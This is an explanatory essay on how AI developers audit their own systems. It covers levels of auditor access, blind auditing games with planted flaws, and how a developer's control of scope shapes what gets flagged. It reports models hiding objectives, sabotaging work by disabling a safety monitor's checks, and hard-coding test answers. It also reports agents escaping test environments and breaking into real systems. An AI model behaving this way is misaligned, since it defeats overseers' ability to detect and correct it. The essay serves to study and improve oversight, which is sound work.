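# Internal audits and self-assessments by AI developers: access to the system and the developer's control over what is flagged

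## What internal audits and self-assessments are, and the problem they raise

AI developers assess the risks of their own systems, and much of what the public knows about those risks comes from what the developers publish. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with internal monitoring, internal tests and evidence about an unreleased model. People outside the company cannot check most of this support without its permission.

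The rating had been "very low" in February. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic raised it to reflect uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported the older rating. The people who made that judgement knew more about the models than almost any outsider, and they worked for the company that sells them. Most disagreement about how far to rely on a developer's account of its own products starts from these two facts.

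### Audits, evaluations and self-assessments

An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, that measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In their study of algorithmic auditors, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) describe an auditor as someone who evaluates a system against specific criteria and then delivers findings and recommendations to the company, the public or another body such as a regulator. A model's score on a test of hacking skill is therefore an evaluation result, and it becomes part of an audit when someone compares it with a criterion and reports whether the system met it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It holds that an effective external audit has to reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on, whereas proposals for risk and impact assessments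 mostly concern work inside the company.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes independence in its definition of an audit, but *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) notes that what people call an AI audit often lacks independent oversight.

A self-assessment is a developer's own judgement of its system's risks, whoever in the company makes it. An internal audit is narrower. It is a structured check of a system or its safeguards by people inside the company who did not build what they check. An engineer who tests her own safety filter and reports that it works has made a self-assessment. If a colleague from another department tests the filter against a written standard, that is an internal audit. The colleague is independent of the engineer, but both answer to the same employer.

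Anthropic's first published exercise of this kind had both layers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, two employees who did not write the report, wrote an internal review of it, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, wrote an outside one. Anthropic withheld some passages from the public. According to the full text it released (Anthropic, 2025), it showed these passages to both groups of reviewers and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate.

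Several other terms recur in these documents. A developer trains a model, and a deployer uses one in a product or in its own work. One company can be both. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine its responses. Whoever holds them can run, inspect and alter the model. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A system card is the document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities, testing and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August report makes eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which risks it will test for and how it will respond to them. One example is Anthropic's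 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. It also contains rules on the scope of risk reports, on redactions and on external review.

Deployers also assess themselves, usually from a weaker position than developers. Davis, Martin and Moon describe a market in which a few suppliers provide the models that other firms build into millions of products, so a firm may be responsible for a failure but have little control over the component that caused it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool knows its own patients and can track the tool's mistakes, but it may never see the training data.

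### First-, second- and third-party audits

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also sort audits by who conducts them. A company's own team conducts first-party, or internal, audits. Contractors conduct second-party audits. Researchers or organisations with no contractual relationship with the company conduct third-party audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the same scheme and counts the big consulting firms, which sell audits as a service, as second parties. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, counts journalists as third parties, such as those at ProPublica who examined software that predicts reoffending.

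First-party auditors tend to have better access than third-party auditors but disclose less. In the survey behind *Who Audits the Auditors?*, no first-party auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. Half of the third-party auditors said that they always disclosed their results, while first- and second-party auditors reported being unable to do so. The groups were very small, with 12, 16 and 11 people, so the percentages indicate little more than a direction.

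In a Marketplace interview, *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock put the tradeoff more bluntly, saying that insiders can see everything but do not tell the public what they find, that contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and that the outsiders who do publish have the least access. The survey does not quite support the last point, since contractors complained about access slightly more often than outsiders did, though the groups were so small that one or two people could account for the gap. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) places contractors in between, because they may have privileged access to internal documents but can face the same doubts about their independence as an internal team.

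A contractor whom the developer pays can look like an outsider, and companies have advertised such work as if it came from one. The hiring-software company pymetrics engaged two academics, Wilson and Mislove, to audit its candidate-screening system. They examined the code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their methods and results in full, which is far more than most contractors do. Pymetrics then marketed the work as a "third-party audit". Members of the research community objected in an open letter, because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. By the definitions above, they were right that it was not a third-party audit. The audit may still have been good, and the published method lets other people judge that.

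An unpaid agreement with a developer can also blur the categories. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research under such an agreement. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and added a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final wording for the system card. Being unpaid sets METR apart from a hired contractor, but because it worked under an agreement with the developer, it also fails the strict test for a third party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns, based on the record of auditing in other fields, that even auditors who pass that test can have conflicts of interest.

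### The argument from access to selection

The case for treating self-assessments with caution rests on four premises.

1. Finding serious problems in an AI system often requires access from inside the company.
2. The developer controls that access.
3. Whoever controls access and scope (the systems, risks and period that an assessment covers) influences what gets flagged, that is, marked as a concern that others must hear about.
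4. The developer gains from favourable findings.

If all four hold, the best-informed assessment of a system is also the one most open to selection. Selection includes both innocent and deliberate omissions, and it can happen at any stage from the first search to publication. Control over access and scope makes it possible. Even a company with nothing at stake would leave things out, but the developer's interest in a good result gives it a reason to leave out bad news in particular.

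A developer's risk rating can be correct even when its report doesn't give readers enough evidence to confirm it. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with models automating research and development, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The evidence relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but evidence gathered after the model's release, including METR's own tests, changed its mind.

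Few people dispute the first premise as long as it includes the word "often". The August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's automated filters against biological-weapons misuse did not run on its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges with its models. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. To learn whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic used a model to scan every message people had sent in that period, which nobody with access only to the public product could have done. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly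 concerning misuse.

Outsiders do find serious problems without such access, as ProPublica did, and an outside tip led Anthropic in April 2026 to contractors who had obtained a key to models beyond their assigned work. Developers can also miss problems despite having access. Anthropic had access to the raw transcripts for the eleven months in which it did not notice that its filters were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes something similar. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It found a fourth only after it began assembling material to share with METR, and then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. So a developer is "best-informed" only in the sense that it is best placed to find out, and it may have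 looked for much less than it could find.

The second premise is close to current practice. A member of the US Congress asked Anthropic in August 2026 for the logs of those incidents. The company did not release them, and Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter (2026) that it had also not fully answered most of the questions. When a developer does grant access, it can restrict what outside reviewers may disclose. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to extensive non-public data and kept the right to redact it. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. By contrast, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*,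 a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that it had relied on no important redacted information except where the report said so.

People can reasonably dispute how firm the developer's control is. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in the company's governance structure, to request external review of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Next Web reported that, by mid-August, the trust had not requested a review.

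The February risk report bears on the third premise. It did not treat the human feedback platforms as a possible source of risk, so the missing filters fell outside its scope, and Anthropic published a rating of "very low" that it has since corrected to "low". This could have happened without bad faith, but discretion over scope also leaves room for bad faith. The AI Now Institute makes this complaint about the European Union's Digital Services Act, because the Act's broad duty to audit for "systemic risks" lets the auditing party examine only the issues that threaten it least.

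A developer's power to censor a review need not change its conclusions, but the developer can also shape the review by choosing what the reviewers read. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. But they based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

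The fourth premise is the most contested. Some support for it comes from auditors interviewed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, who described companies that preferred not to look for problems. The head of internal audit at a social media company recalled being told that investigating would reveal a problem that the company would then have to fix. Others said that lawyers discouraged audits because not knowing about a problem offers some protection in court. Careful auditing also costs money, which a competitor can save by doing less of it.

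Some companies, however, have found things that made them look bad and acted on or published them. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Anthropic raised its own risk rating even though it thought the lower one was defensible, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes several unflattering disclosures in the August document, including a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. A developer has reasons to want bad news early, since a hidden flaw may later harm its customers or its reputation. These cases refute the crude version of the premise, that a company reports only what flatters it. But they cannot show how much stays unreported, because nobody outside a company can compare its published findings with the rest. A disproportionate share of them also come from Anthropic. According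 to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards as of August 2026.

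## Access: what an auditor inside the company can find

The first of the four premises is that finding serious problems in an AI system often requires access from inside the company. A company can give an auditor an interface for sending questions, the model's weights, the training data or time with its engineers, and each helps the auditor find different problems. Researchers have also begun to plant flaws in models and measure which auditors find them, so the premise now has some experimental support.

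### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box, grey-box, white-box and "outside-the-box" access.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to run a standard test set, try by hand to provoke harmful answers, or search automatically for inputs that make the system fail. Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that an informative audit needs at least this much access. Querying a system produces concrete evidence about that system, and the method works the same way regardless of the system's internal design.

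Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. An auditor trying to get past a model's refusals can then see whether a change of wording has made a forbidden answer slightly more likely, which is hard to tell from the refusals alone.

White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. With gradients, an auditor can search for damaging inputs far more efficiently and find some that people would never think of, such as strings of apparent gibberish that switch off a model's safeguards. White-box access also lets the auditor train the model further. Developers train models to withhold harmful abilities, but a small number of new examples can bring those abilities back,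 so an auditor who can retrain a model can find out what someone who stole it might get it to do.

Inspecting activations can also give some evidence that a problem is absent, which queries can rarely do. Casper and colleagues use the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If she questions the model and finds no pandering, she may have asked the wrong questions. But if she can read the activations, and no classifier can tell from them whether the user is conservative or liberal, she has a much better reason to think that the model will not treat the two differently.

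Outside-the-box access gives an auditor information about how a company built and uses the system, including code, documents, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. It lets an auditor trace a fault to its source and judge whether the developer handled it responsibly. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that earlier users had overlooked. They could do so because the datasets were public, whereas only a company's staff, or someone they gave access, could have examined a proprietary dataset.

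An auditor can also learn from the company's staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied sample data from its tests, and employees answered questions in writing and in interviews. One question concerned a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of a model. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the later model Claude Opus 4.6, METR learned from private correspondence that an automated scan of the model's training tasks had failed on 4% of them. It also learned that a test of the model's skill at carrying out hidden side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that skill. The problems with the test made METR slightly less worried about the skill and slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments. METR could not have discovered the scan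 failure or the test's problems by querying the model.

An auditor can have outside-the-box access without the other kinds. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating, but, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they had no black-box access to the main model involved, so they could not query it.

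Developers resist giving outsiders deeper access partly because they fear leaks. In 2021, Google also told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They think companies can manage the risk of leaks, for instance with an interface that lets auditors run white-box analyses without copying the weights, or with secure rooms on the company's premises. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, are a variant of the second idea. When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had been essentially black-box.

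### An internal audit in five stages

Employees can have all of this access before a product exists. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how they could use it. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The audit process it proposes has five stages, and each produces documents so that someone can later reconstruct what the company knew and decided.

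| Stage | Main documents |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements; statement of the company's AI principles; ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved; overview of the system; review of earlier design records; findings from interviews |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of expected records; model cards; datasheets |
| Testing | Results of adversarial tests; chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
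| Reflection | Updated risk analysis; plan for fixing problems; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the audit process with an invented client that wants a smile detector to trigger the cameras in its photo booths. During scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could harm, but they hardly examine the system itself. The stakes look low, since the worst outcome seems to be a disappointed customer.

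During mapping, the auditors interview the engineers building the detector and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which a team lists the ways a design could fail before anyone tests it. They find that the booth may exclude some autistic people, and people from cultures with different customs about smiling in photographs.

In the artifact collection stage, the auditors gather the records that the development team should have kept. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains and how it was collected. The detector's datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or younger. A model card describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. The detector's model card includes a warning that someone might mistake a smile for a sign of happiness. Such records may be scattered among teams or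 missing, in which case the auditors have to demand them or write them.

The auditors don't try to make the detector fail until the testing stage, when they use the list of failures from the mapping stage to decide what to try. They find it works worse for some under-represented groups. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on remedies with the engineers, such as retraining the detector on more varied photographs and turning the automatic trigger off by default. A second invented client wants a tool that screens families for child abuse. The same process may end with the company cancelling that project, because a missed case may leave a child dead and a false alarm may break up a family.

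An outsider could do some of this. Anyone could test a booth in use by standing in front of it, and could learn part of what scoping covers from the client's advertising. But mapping and artifact collection depend on interviews and records that the company controls. An outsider who noticed that the booth ignored older customers could publish that finding without knowing whether the training photographs, the camera or some setting caused this. An outsider also could not carry out the remedies.

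Timing matters at least as much. Outside audits usually begin after release, when the system may already have harmed people, whereas an internal team can recommend changes or cancellation before anyone has used it. Another reason to audit advanced AI models early is that developers may use them internally. Anthropic, for example, uses its existing models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents when building new models, so a faulty model could do damage inside the company that the public would never see.

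Both of Raji and colleagues' cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate only what an internal team could find. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn them against letting audits become "simply acts of reputation management". They note that internal audits have helped control risk in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, but as one part of a wider system of required checks.

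### Blind tests with planted flaws

Researchers measure the value of access with auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model trained to pursue high scores by unintended means and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team limited to queries did not find it, while teams with access to the weights and training data did.

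This is the most direct evidence for the premise, but it is thin. Only one team worked without inside access, and another might have been luckier or more skilled. Because inside access included both the weights and the training data, it is also hard to say which was decisive. The difference matters because an auditor who needs the data gains little from a company that offers only the weights.

Anthropic has since run a game to test its own pre-release audit. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues prepared five models, three of which sabotaged Anthropic's work. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur stopped the crashes by disabling the monitor's checks for misaligned behaviour. An automated auditing agent tested all five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role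 in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The agent on its own caught only one of the three. It had nearly always recognised the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it left out the evidence when it summarised thousands of them, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The company would have missed this evidence, which was already in its files, if it had relied on the summary.

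Bowman's audit relied on the models' behaviour and did not require reading their weights. The insider's advantage was having the models before release and knowing what work inside Anthropic looks like. The sabotaging models misbehaved mainly on that work, but they were easier to catch because they also sabotaged some unrelated coding tasks.

Treutlein and colleagues' main caveat is that the sabotage was overt. Nobody had trained the models to hide it, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The result therefore shows that the audit can catch a model that makes little effort to avoid detection, but it is much weaker evidence about models that behave well whenever they suspect a test. METR raised this worry about the real audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic had every kind of access and still missed some misaligned behaviours that were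 found in other ways. METR considered these behaviours minor, but they gave it the impression that similar ones might remain undetected.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark that allows a broader comparison of tools. It contains 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to admit to it. An AI agent acted as the auditor and made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

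The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This black-box technique beat every tool that read or altered the models' activations. Some of these white-box tools helped with the easier models, but one that altered activations to make a model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the models began admitting to faults they did not have and the agent pursued those instead. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

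These results are evidence that an auditor doesn't need the weights, but they may partly reflect the agent's limitations. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence it already had. A stronger auditor might get more out of the same white-box tools. The successful black-box tools also go beyond what a chat interface normally allows, so an outsider with an ordinary account may have less access than the benchmark's "black-box" auditor.

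Evidence from medicine also suggests that an auditor who can query a model may gain little from seeing its weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on data from a stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies with one flaw each. In some copies, for instance, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited the models by querying them, without being told that anyone had planted flaws, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Giving it the weights of two unflawed neural networks barely improved its descriptions of them, which accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Liu and Yang's earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), reached a similar conclusion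 with simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights.

However, the prompt helped GPT-6 Astra by naming the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for those kinds found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of its 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but small. It listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw.

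The clinical results are compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument because the systems differ in how many inputs they can receive. The stroke models take 25 variables, many of which can only be yes or no, so a patient auditor can map most of what such a model does. A language model accepts any text, so an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may miss misbehavior that occurs only in rare situations. The case for looking inside is therefore strongest for large general-purpose models, although the white-box tools tested so far have not reliably provided the expected benefit.

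### Trading data and computing power for access

Goyal and colleagues ask whether an auditor can make up for a lack of access with more data or computing power. If so, a regulator could demand whichever of these a company objects to least.

Their method replaces the auditor with a probe, a small neural network *h* that takes the information *S* an auditor has obtained and estimates the quantity of interest, ψ, such as how unequally a model treats two groups. They vary three resources: the level of access *ℓ*, the number of queries or transcripts *n*, and the size of the probe *p*, a proxy for computing power. For each combination *r* = (*ℓ*, *n*, *p*) they train the probe repeatedly and record the best performance, *P*(*r*). Combinations with equal performance form a level curve. If a curve passes through high access with little data and low access with plenty of data, an auditor can make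 up for less access with more data. *P*(*r*) is a lower limit on achievable performance, since a better method might do more with the same resources.

Goyal and colleagues applied this to three kinds of audit. For fairness, they trained 1,650 small classifiers and had the probe estimate the gap between the average predictions for two groups:

gap = | E[*f*(*x*) given group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) given group 0] |

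Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's prediction for a person with characteristics *x*, and E is the average. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the amount of data. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, because the gap is defined by the classifier's outputs and anyone with enough of them can calculate it. A company therefore has a fair argument for withholding its internals when an audit measures this gap, if it allows plenty of queries.

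The argument fails if the company cheats. In the manipulation audit, a developer sometimes answered a question about one input with the classifier's response to another, chosen so that the answer changed but looked plausible. Goyal and colleagues used AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the probe separated honest from manipulated responses. With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

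No amount of data could replace access in this case. But the average gains add up to a score of only about 0.7, and the manipulating developer was not very thorough. It handed over genuine internal values for the wrong input, so the probe could detect that they did not match the question. The experiment did not include a developer that also fabricated the internal values, which would be harder to catch.

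The third audit tested whether a probe could detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to judge from a question and a reply whether the model had given an answer it knew to be false. Access mattered most, but nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. That layer added 0.13 to the average score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Thirty times as much data therefore nearly made up for the missing layer, and for one model, Mistral, it fully did.

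The exchange rate may be useless outside the laboratory, because the probes were trained on one kind of lie, told by models instructed to deceive. With maximum data and access, they scored 0.99 on that kind but averaged 0.67 on kinds they had not seen. For two of the models tested, the probes did no better than guessing when the model gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. Beyond a certain point, extra transcripts made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and for some kinds so did access to more layers, perhaps because the probes fitted their training examples too closely. An auditor of an unreleased model seldom knows in advance how it will deceive, if it does, so the lower figures are probably more relevant.

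The study also tested no access beyond the model's activations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that others could extend the method to training data, documents and deployment logs. Insiders have the clearest advantage with these kinds of access, because extra queries from outside are a poor substitute for records such as the stored messages that Anthropic searched after the lapse in its biological-weapons filters. But when the fault lies in a model's outputs, a capable outsider with generous black-box access can increasingly match an insider who has the weights.

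### A reason to look

An auditor with access still has to decide what to examine. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent investigated a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A tool that read the model's activations gave the agent a good clue by pointing to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the solutions were real. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis, since checking one against the evidence is easy. Liu and Yang's auditor mostly avoided this difficulty because its prompt specified which kinds of flaw to report.

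An internal audit also depends on the company choosing to examine the system. Raji and colleagues' five stages begin after that choice has been made. They consider deciding which systems to audit, and why, equally important, but leave it out of their framework and describe it as discretionary, depending on the industry, the organisation and the audit team's resources. A company could therefore complete all five stages for its photo booths without ever auditing its child-abuse screening tool.

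*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes, and finds a similar division among outside evaluators. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any of the models. The reverse also occurred when an institute ran tests that others had devised, which the paper calls "execution without design". An internal audit team with full access to everything the company owns can end up in that position if its managers decide which systems and risks it may examine.

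## Flagging: how a developer decides what counts as a concern

The third premise is that whoever controls access and scope influences what gets flagged. Even an audit team with complete access may tell the public very little, because several decisions determine whether a problem in a system appears in a published report, and the developer usually makes all of them.

### Where a problem can drop out

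A problem may lie outside the scope of the assessment, so nobody looks for it. It may be in scope, but the auditors miss it. They may find it but judge it not important enough to report. Or they may report it to their managers, who decide not to publish it.

Problems can be found but not flagged even when no manager has something to hide, and this is easy to overlook. In Anthropic's blind test, an automated agent with no motive to hide anything recognised sabotage in individual transcripts but left it out of its summary.

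Because a problem has to get past every one of these decisions, the losses multiply:

share of problems made public = share in scope × share found × share flagged × share published

Each share is a proportion of the problems that passed the previous step, so the "share found" is the proportion of in-scope problems that the auditors find. Experiments with planted flaws estimate only the share found, because the researchers have already decided what is in scope and the auditors have no reason to withhold a finding.

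Suppose that a system has 100 problems and that three groups could assess it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Assessors | In scope | Found | Flagged | Published | Problems found | Problems made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company insiders | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 56 | 16.8 |
| Outsiders with black-box access | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 22.5 | 20.3 |
| Outsiders with inside access | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 63 | 41.9 |

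The insiders find 56 problems but publish only about 17, because they dismiss two-fifths of them as immaterial and the company withholds half of the rest. The outsiders with black-box access find only about 22 but publish about 20, slightly more than the insiders. The outsiders with inside access find 63 and publish about 42, even though the company makes them hold back 30% of what they flag.

The ranking depends on the numbers chosen. If the company published 70% instead of 50% of the problems its insiders flagged, it would disclose about 24, more than the outsiders with black-box access would. The example shows only that better access doesn't necessarily lead to better public information.

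The formula also gives every problem equal weight. The insiders' 17 problems may be worth more than the outsiders' 20 if they include the few that could kill someone, but they are worth much less if the company withholds those few.

Changing one share may change the others. If a law forced the company to publish 95% of what its insiders flag, and the other shares stayed the same, the formula would give about 32 public problems instead of 17. But a company that knows it must publish may choose to examine less. If it cut the share in scope from 0.7 to 0.4, the total would be about 18, almost the same as without the law. The auditors Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed described companies that avoided looking for problems for roughly this reason.

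Finally, the formula ignores repairs that nobody announces. The insiders in the example flag about 34 problems, and if the company fixes all of them, its users are safer than a reader would conclude from the 17 published problems. Outsiders can't fix anything themselves. But an unannounced repair doesn't help other developers with the same fault. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed its recent safeguard failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps.

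### Concealment, motivated judgement and blind spots

A reader who sees 17 problems in a report cannot work out which share was low, let alone why. A problem may be missing because of concealment, motivated judgement or an honest blind spot, and the report looks the same in each case. In concealment, people at the company know that a finding is a serious concern and keep it from others. In motivated judgement, they sincerely conclude that it is minor, but they would have examined the evidence harder if it had pointed to a conclusion they liked less. With an honest blind spot, nobody thought of the problem, and a company with nothing at stake could have missed it too.

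Internal records can expose concealment by showing what people knew at the time. Motivated judgement is harder to establish because the people exercising it believe what they write. The direction of a company's errors offers some evidence, since careless mistakes should sometimes make the company look worse than it is. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, whose summary had overstated the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section gave it as "very low". A single correction proves little, but a long list would show whether the errors tend to favour the company.

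The cause also affects which remedy could work. A duty to publish may deter developers from concealing problems, but it cannot help with a problem nobody has noticed.

### The filters that did not run

Anthropic's biological-weapons filters lapsed for eleven months on its human feedback platforms, and about 133 million exchanges went through unfiltered. This was first of all a failure of scope, because the February risk report left these platforms out and the people writing it therefore had no reason to check them.

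If they had checked, they might still have missed the problem. The setting that caused it, which Anthropic intended only for internal use, had also switched off the logging, so a reviewer would have seen no alarms in the logs, just as on a platform with working filters and well-behaved users.

The lapse ended in April 2026, but The Next Web's account does not explain how Anthropic discovered it. The outside tip that month was about a different failure on the same platforms, in which contractors had obtained a key to other models.

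Of the 1,197 transcripts that Anthropic's later scan flagged, 757 came from its own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read only the other 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but they identified a few conversations that could have both harmless and harmful uses.

Choosing which transcripts to read was itself a judgement about materiality, because it treated the origin of most of them as a sign that they were innocent. That assumption is weak for red-teaming, where a malicious contractor's requests would have looked like part of the work. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The random sample gives some protection, but if 35 of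 the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The discovery made Anthropic less confident in the rest of its safeguards, and it wrote that it now saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low" for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's response was sensible even if nobody had misused the models, because a company that overlooked a whole set of platforms for eleven months has reason to think that its scope is narrower than it believed and that it is missing other things.

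The most likely explanation is an honest oversight. A side effect of a setting caused the failure, and Anthropic published it and corrected an old rating when it could have quietly fixed the setting. But nearly everything the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic, which disclosed it about four months after the lapse ended.

### The incident that the search missed

The evidence from the cybersecurity tests was in Anthropic's files, but nobody had looked for it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the timeline. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it published on 30 July.

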